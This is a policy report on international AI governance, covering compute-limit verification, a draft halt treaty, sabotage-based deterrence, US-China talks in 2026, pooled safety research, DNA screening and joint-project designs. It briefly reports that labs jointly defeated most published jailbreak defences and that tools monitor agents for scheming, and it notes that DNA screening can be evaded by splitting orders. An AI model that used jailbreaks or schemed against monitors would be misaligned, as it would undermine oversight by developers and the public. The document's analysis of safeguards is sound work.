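New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies supply the fast memory. Inspectors at these few sites could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

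Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but linked only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of 29,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

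Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owner is using them for. The owner would declare each large computing job, including its code, data and expected number of operations. The European Union already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but no country is known to declare its training runs to a rival.

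Inspectors could test these declarations by rerunning parts of the declared work and comparing the results. If a data centre divided its records into 10,000 pieces and falsified 1% of them, inspectors who reran 300 pieces chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. They could also measure power use and network traffic, since training usually moves far more data between chips than serving customers does. Slow cables between groups of chips would make large training runs impractical while leaving the chips usable for serving customers.

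Chips could eventually do some of this monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that built-in controls that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Until such controls exist, they want either inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips or the chips to stay switched off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, which combine security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from people such as whistleblowers. Several weak methods can be effective when combined. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. However, a government that controls the building, the power company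 and the staff could defeat several methods at once.

A challenge inspection lets a country demand access to a site that its rival has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for such inspections since 1997, but no country is known to have requested one. A country that accuses another faces embarrassment if it is wrong and has to act if it is right.

Any response also has to be fast. The 29,000 chips in the example would take 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but 290,000 chips would take ten. A country with that many chips in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and finish the computation before its rivals had agreed on sanctions.

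### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ soon stops covering the models it was meant to prevent:

| Years after the limit is set | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
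| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 |

After a year, the run is already slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. Regulators can lower the limit, but then they have to monitor many more sites. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. If AI systems now do much of the research, progress may be faster than the historical rate.

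Developers could also spread a training run across many places. A hundred sites with 290 chips each would each draw about 0.3 megawatts, no more than many ordinary businesses. This is difficult because normal training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods exchange data much less often. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used one of these methods to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. The run is evidence that the method works, but it took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the example, so it doesn't show that the method would work at the frontier.

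A limit on initial training also does not cover the reinforcement learning that developers do afterwards, which made much of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Inspectors could count this computing towards the limit, but it would be harder to recognise because the model spends a lot of this stage producing answers, much as it does for customers. Once training ends, the same 29,000 chips can run many copies of the finished model, including copies that do AI research, without using any more of the training allowance.

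### A treaty to prevent premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty with these problems in mind. They fear that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, whereas Amodei wants development to continue more slowly.

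| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors on site both approve |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

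The ban would have covered some models already released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the earlier arithmetic, 290 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is far too few chips to detect by satellite, so the treaty depends on controlling even small groups of them. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the limit, even if their owner used them more efficiently than in the 290-chip example.

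Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals, one of which would ban training runs starting at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes 290,000 chips for 100 days and would be very hard to hide, but a ban starting there would still permit smaller runs that could produce models much more capable than those Scher and colleagues would allow.

Each country would have to move its larger groups of chips into declared sites and submit a register of them within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then update the register every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved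 it.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips and methods of dispersed training. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, because otherwise the limits would weaken over time, as in the table above. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and track where they work. Monitoring researchers is much more intrusive than counting chips. A researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook, and useful research on efficiency often looks the same whether it is meant to produce a cheaper medical model or a step towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more.

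A country must open a site to a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed to the inspection by consensus. This is a serious weakness, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, though both countries might then refuse to sign.

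If a country broke the rules, the others would normally first ask it for an explanation, due within five days, and then impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres, and the council would review them afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips first.

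A nuclear power seems unlikely to accept an air strike because it once signed such a promise. Five days is also a long time, because once the inspectors had left, the 29,000 chips in the example could do 10²⁴ operations in a single day. One banned run would probably not produce superintelligence, but the violator could carry on. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's data centres, although they leave these switches out of the treaty itself.

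Part of the treaty's design is also out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, governments would also have to control how people use them, with more invasive checks. By Amodei's account, such models existed a year later, so a treaty signed now would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

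### Deterrence by threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would honour a voluntary halt. Armed forces want some of the abilities a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They argue that countries will instead deter one another by threatening to disable any project that might produce superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

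A country would start by spying on the rival project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site. If that seemed insufficient, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the milder steps would usually be enough. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and putting one underground would add years of construction and enormous cost.

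In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and joint pacing is worth 3. If a rival has a chance q of disabling the lone racer's project, leaving it with 0, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average. Joint pacing is then better whenever q is above 25%. A threat to disable a project can therefore deter racing even if the attempt would often fail, provided the other side believes the threat.

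But the country making the threat must also be willing to carry it out against a nuclear power, and to do so in time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can wait because it could still strike back after an attack. A country that waits until its rival controls a superintelligence may no longer be able to retaliate, so it has to attack earlier, when it can only guess how close the rival is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it.

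Both conditions may weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better algorithms would also let a project move into smaller sites that spies might miss. An attack on a data centre also does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

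The two approaches have more in common than their supporters' criticisms of each other suggest. The treaty allows sabotage as a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that countries do not attack ordinary data centres by mistake. They suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would protect secrets that a human inspector might remember. Each side would first have to trust the AI inspector, and no countries are known to use such a system on each other.

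A treaty gives countries a way to show, before anyone attacks, that they are complying. Deterrence requires no negotiations and may already be discouraging the most provocative projects. But it gives a cautious country no reliable way to prove that it is being cautious, and a false alarm could start a war.

### Why uranium is easier to account for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors over 700 declared facilities using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

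The basic method of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is bookkeeping. If a plant begins the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 300 kg, it should have 1,100 kg left. Inspectors weigh and test the material, and if they find only 1,070 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 30 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement error limits this method. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error could lose track of 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA considers enough for one weapon.

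This bookkeeping does not work for software because copying a file leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and an inventory would not show that someone had copied it. Chips are more like uranium, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them in much the same way. But ordinary reactor fuel must be enriched further in a specialised plant before it can be used in a nuclear bomb, whereas an AI chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without any physical change. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

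The IAEA's worst failures involved undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme during the years when they were visiting its declared facilities. The IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for hidden activity, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea refused an IAEA special inspection in 1993, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect AI inspections to have the same difficulty. They think governments could monitor known chips even under a low compute limit, but could not find all the hidden ones.

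The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not oblige the United States or China to accept the inspections it requires of countries without nuclear weapons. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they weighed large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-rayed them. The inspectors could check whether a missile had come out without entering the factory. A forbidden AI model could leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors checking an AI agreement would need much more access.

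### The United States and China in late 2026

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first steps towards a system for handling AI incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade talks before the summit, and Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that these discussions covered early warnings of threats. The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which mentions a limit on development.

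The channel is often compared to a nuclear hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sending an alert would also require a country to admit that it had lost control of a model, and might reveal how capable that model was. Existing hotlines have failed under less pressure, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

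*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In October, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the governments were considering AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left large disagreements over AI chips and export controls in place. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the AI dialogue as planned for November and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No results from the dialogue are known as of early December.

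Moving from a hotline to inspections could take a long time. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963. In 1972 they agreed to limit some missiles, relying mainly on satellites to check compliance. They accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only after the 1987 treaty. Scher and colleagues also expect countries to begin with communication channels and limited disclosures. But if Amodei is right about the speed of AI progress, countries will have less time than the 24 years between the hotline and the 1987 treaty.

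The United States is tightening some of its chip controls. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A gap in the controls had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. A new rule meant to close that gap took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

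Supporters believe that export controls make an agreement more likely. If China has fewer chips, the United States can slow down without losing its lead so quickly, and it can offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Some evidence suggests that the controls matter. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Licences also create records of where chips go, which a future register would need. Scher and colleagues would reward members of the treaty by letting them buy chips, and would refuse sales to everyone else.

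Critics reply that the controls give China good reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors cannot see. The controls also encourage smuggling, hidden stockpiles and more efficient algorithms, which all make a compute limit harder to verify. If the United States restricts China's chips while its own companies keep developing quickly, Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down is another way of keeping China behind.

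The controls cannot replace an agreement, because China already has too many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that China has at least 1.1 million, enough for 38 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Whether the controls help to reach an agreement depends largely on what the United States would accept in return for lifting them. China has a reason to accept inspectors if doing so would bring it more chips. If the controls would stay in place whatever it agreed to, it would give up secrets for nothing and would do better to work on making its own chips.

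## Shared safety research, public computing and common defences

Rivals can start shared safety work before they agree how fast to develop AI, because it speeds up protection rather than restricting capabilities as export controls and compute limits do. It can still influence the race, because faster safety progress makes limits on the pace of development easier to sustain.

### Why companies spend too little on safety research

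Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost 10 to develop and, once published, would be worth 4 to each of five firms. Together they would gain 20, twice the cost. But a firm that paid alone would lose 6, while each of its rivals would gain 4 without paying. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay 2 for a net gain of 2.

Even then, each firm would rather let the others pay. If one drops out, the remaining four pay 2.5 each and still gain 1.5, while the firm that left gains 4. If a second leaves, the other three gain 0.67 each. If a third leaves, the last two would lose 1 each, so the project ends.

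A firm will develop the method alone if it expects to gain more than 10 from it, as it might if the method also made its agents more reliable and so easier to sell. The shortage should be worst for work that protects the public without improving anyone's product, and even cost-sharing may not be enough to fund it. If the method cost 25 and was worth 20 to the firms and another 30 to everyone else, the firms would not pay for it even as a group, so governments have a reason to contribute.

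Ho and colleagues make the same point about underfunding and propose an international AI Safety Project, modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and access to the leading companies' models. The main difficulties they see are that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can study new systems up close, and that the companies may not want to show outsiders their most valuable models. No project on that scale exists, but several smaller ones do.

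### Pooled funds and joint studies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million to pay independent researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* described 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. One went to Apollo Research for tools that monitor AI agents for signs of scheming. The forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects.

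The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which is listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The research group SecureBio built the test to find out whether AI could help people do dangerous laboratory work. Every developer needs this information about its models, but none can sell it. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

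The whole fund is about a hundredth of what Anthropic expects to invest in its evaluation work with Accenture. The companies also do a lot of safety research themselves and publish some of it, so the fund is a poor measure of their total effort. But its size suggests they would rather pay for work they control.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger pool, the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed it from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon were also providing computing power. Mia Glaese of OpenAI said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems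 "won't be solved by any one organisation working in isolation". The project began in July 2025, so it is too early to judge its research.

Rivals can also exchange work without pooling money. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models using safety tests they had already built. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help simulated users cause harm. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Free riding is harder in such an exchange because either company can stop if the other does.

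Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training) and similar attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a common framework for jailbreaks and is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026.

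*Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues on a 2019 strategy meeting, repeated earlier advice to begin cooperation with "concrete issues with lower stakes" and build on it later. Joint tests fit that advice well, but there is less evidence that they lead to broader cooperation. More than a year after testing each other's models, OpenAI and Anthropic still had no shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

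### Free test tools

Some developers of safety tools give them away. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. British taxpayers fund it, and anyone may use it. METR has moved its own tests to Inspect. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to hold long conversations with a model and look for bad behaviour. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models from several companies.

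Anthropic had its own use for such a tool, so publishing it cost little extra. If a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 12 to its developer, the developer will build it without help, and sharing it then gives four rivals a gain of 4 each. Companies may therefore share many tools while neglecting those that no single company needs enough to build alone. Releasing a tool for free also does not oblige anyone to run it or publish the results.

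### Public computing

Safety researchers outside the companies need chips as well as grants. Several governments provide them, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier developer:

| Computing resource | Who pays | Who may use it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Federal agencies, with donations from companies | Researchers and teachers at American institutions | Time on many public and donated machines |
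| Isambard-AI (UK) | British government | Mainly British researchers | 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| JUPITER (EU, in Germany) | EU and German governments | European researchers and companies | About 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 1 million Google chips |

Anthropic expected the Google agreement to supply more than a gigawatt of computing in 2026, enough to power about a million H100s. Isambard-AI has roughly 0.5% as many chips and JUPITER roughly 2.4%, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 530 days using all of Isambard-AI, or about 120 days using all of JUPITER. Both machines also have to serve scientists in other fields.

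The American programme had supported more than 400 research teams by August 2025, and its first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI. The task force that designed it recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress is not known to have approved anything close to that amount. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and the EU wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

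Most of this computing is meant for purposes other than safety. Researchers have used European machines to train EuroLLM, a language model that covers all the EU's official languages, and the gigafactories are meant to help European companies compete. A government that wants public computing to be used for safety research has to reserve time for it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have tried to build a common defence for longer than AI developers have. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), five major suppliers responded to such concerns in 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreeing on a screening protocol.

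A careful supplier handles an order in four steps:

1. It checks who the customer is, using records such as institutional affiliations, publications and sanctions lists.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If something matches, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain what it is for.
4. The supplier fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer.

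Comparing sequences is cheap because good software is free, and the main expense is people. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

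A supplier that skips screening saves money, delivers faster and can take orders that others refuse. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, complains about this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and asks Congress to regulate the industry. A supplier that doesn't screen is also unlikely to be held responsible for misuse, because investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports an estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened.

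IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier, and aims for 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in tests. If an attacker picks suppliers at random, 80% of them screen, and screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, the first attempt succeeds 28% of the time. If nothing happens after a refusal, the attacker can keep trying until an order gets through. If half of all refusals lead to an arrest or persuade the attacker to give up, the overall chance of success is 44%. Refusing an order is much less useful if nobody reports it. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot tell which suppliers screen.

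On 5 November 2026, the White House adopted a stricter DNA screening policy to replace a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

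The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still save money by not screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports two other weaknesses that biosecurity experts have identified. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new machines for making DNA in the laboratory but not the many already in use.

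The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need the list in order to comply, but IFP warns that attackers can use such lists to see which suppliers to avoid. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this problem. Both houses of Congress have bills that would extend screening to privately funded orders. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The FAI helped to organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

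A law requiring screening could raise costs for new suppliers and so protect established ones. Hovde and colleagues, who favour mandatory screening, think this unlikely because the software is free and small companies mostly compete on specialised products. Suppliers also told them that the largest cost came from uncertainty about how much screening was enough, which a clear rule would reduce.

American rules may also influence suppliers abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening more effectively than diplomacy.

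Screening technology also has to improve. *CRC-Screen* (2026) explains that similarity-based software can miss short fragments, as well as proteins that AI has redesigned to look unfamiliar while keeping their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins. The watermark could help suppliers recognise designs from participating developers, but an attacker could use a model that doesn't add one.

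The suppliers' voluntary protocol showed that screening was practical, and most of the industry adopted it. After 17 years, suppliers that ignored it still had an advantage. AI developers that agree on common safeguards will probably face the same problem wherever the safeguards cost money and customers do not notice them.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico pooled their defences much faster. In April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months because nobody had equipment ready to stop it at that depth. Six days after engineers capped the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a shared containment system. ConocoPhillips' *New oil spill containment system to protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010) put the initial commitment at $1 billion, and Bud's Offshore Energy's *Marine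 Well Containment Company* (2010) reported that each founder would pay a quarter.

The most important piece is a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that a crew lowers onto a leaking well to shut off the oil or divert it to ships. The first version of the system was ready in February 2011. The company's chief executive told Congress that it could handle 60,000 barrels a day in water up to 8,000 feet deep, 3,000 feet deeper than Macondo (Massey, 2011, *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*). The company now has five capping stacks and enough oil-capture equipment for two ships, according to ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)*.

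By March 2011 there were ten members, each with an equal share and vote. They had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's recent deepwater wells. Other operators can pay for access one well at a time. One company would have had to spend $1 billion on equipment it might never use, whereas ten equal partners would spend $100 million each. Sharing the equipment also gave away no commercial advantage, because a capping stack does not help anyone find oil.

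The US government suspended deepwater drilling after the accident, and from November 2010 the federal offshore regulator, BOEMRE, required operators to show that they could contain a blowout. When it approved the tenth deepwater well since the industry had demonstrated its containment equipment, the agency's director, Michael Bromwich, said that BOEMRE would reject any application without the necessary containment.

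An operator could therefore no longer save money by going without containment, the way a DNA supplier can by skipping screening. The four founders announced their plan before the new requirement took effect, so the regulator did not force them to begin. The requirement probably mattered more in persuading others to join or pay. The regulator also accepted a competing system. Noble Energy received the first new deepwater permit after contracting with the Helix Well Containment Group, whose members were mostly smaller companies, so the founders of the larger system could not use it to keep rivals out of the Gulf.

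The system helps only after a well is out of control. Claims Journal (2010) quoted Representative Edward Markey, who welcomed the system but wanted the companies to spend more on preventing blowouts. Oil companies had again pooled their defences only after a disaster, having founded a similar organisation after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Can shared safety work speed up the race?

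The containment system also helped the companies return to drilling, and Massey told Congress that several new permits relied on it. Safety work in AI can likewise make it easier to build and sell more powerful systems.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI safer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, has argued that the work had only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress and that safety researchers needed it before they could tackle harder problems.

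Other safety work does much less to improve capabilities. A virology test can show that a model is dangerous without making it more useful, and OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach used computing power that could have gone to research. But labelling work as safety research doesn't show which kind it is. A 2024 study led by Richard Ren found that scores on many popular safety tests rose along with models' general abilities. A fund that rewarded higher scores on those tests could therefore pay for ordinary AI progress.

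A shared project can be worthwhile even if it speeds up capabilities as well as safety. Suppose capabilities advance by 10 points a year and safety by 5, so the gap between them grows by 5 points a year. If a project adds 2 points a year to safety and 1 to capabilities, the gap grows by only 4. If it adds 2 to each, the gap grows as fast as before, and everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner.

Public computing seems too small to affect the frontier directly, but research advances do not always need many chips. Google's researchers trained the larger of the original transformer models on eight chips in three and a half days. A public programme that supports thousands of researchers could produce another such advance, and its users would normally publish it, so any developer could copy it.

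Funders can reduce this risk by choosing projects carefully and limiting what outsiders receive. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop many tests using only a model's ordinary interface. Those who study a model's internal workings need the model itself, but often not the newest one. Companies could therefore give a shared safety programme older models and keep the methods behind their latest systems secret. However, researchers would then discover some dangers only after newer models were in use.

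## Building the technology in one joint project

Companies that share safety research still compete to build the most capable models. A joint project would end that competition by putting the rivals' researchers, chips and models into one organisation. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, Altman called one of them the "Demis plan", after an idea Demis Hassabis put forward about ten years ago. Under it, a body similar to the physics laboratory CERN would merge the main AI companies, or at least combine their output, and supply new models to the countries that cooperated. Altman preferred an international inspectorate like the IAEA. He said that either idea would need large-scale coordination, and that for now OpenAI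 could not give ground to its competitors.

### Three things called a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Member countries share the cost according to national income. Britain and France each paid 23.84% of the first budgets. Germany is now the largest contributor and pays about a fifth. Each country has one vote, whatever it pays. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. In 1993, CERN gave away the software behind the World Wide Web.

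People use "CERN for AI" for three quite different projects:

| Project | What the members share | Who may still build the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research facility | Chips, staff and the resulting models | Anyone |
| Safety laboratory | Research on making AI safe | Anyone |
| Exclusive project | All development above a set limit | Only the project |

CERN is a research facility with no exclusive right to build accelerators, and it raced Fermilab, near Chicago, to find the Higgs boson. A similar AI facility could give its members better models while adding another competitor to the race to develop AI.

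Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project, which would be a safety laboratory, and a separate Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. They expect the Collaborative to struggle because the same systems have harmful uses and many of those countries lack the infrastructure to benefit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats joint research mainly as a way to attract countries to a safety treaty. None of these proposals would prevent a company from racing, so only an exclusive project would end the race by combining the competing developers.

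### Four designs

Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a gradual merger of companies and countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes an exclusive project of that name. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work as well as people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the rules of Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, by Goldstein and Salib (2025), proposes merging a leading laboratory from each country.

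| | Brundage's scenario | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | US–China laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and close allies first, eventually all countries | Any country that signs the treaty | The US and eight allies; others can buy in | The US and China |
| Votes | Undecided; wider approval for riskier decisions | Not specified | US 52%; two-thirds for major decisions | Not specified |
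| Funding | Companies and governments add resources in stages | Member countries; no budget given | Members buy shares | Both governments |
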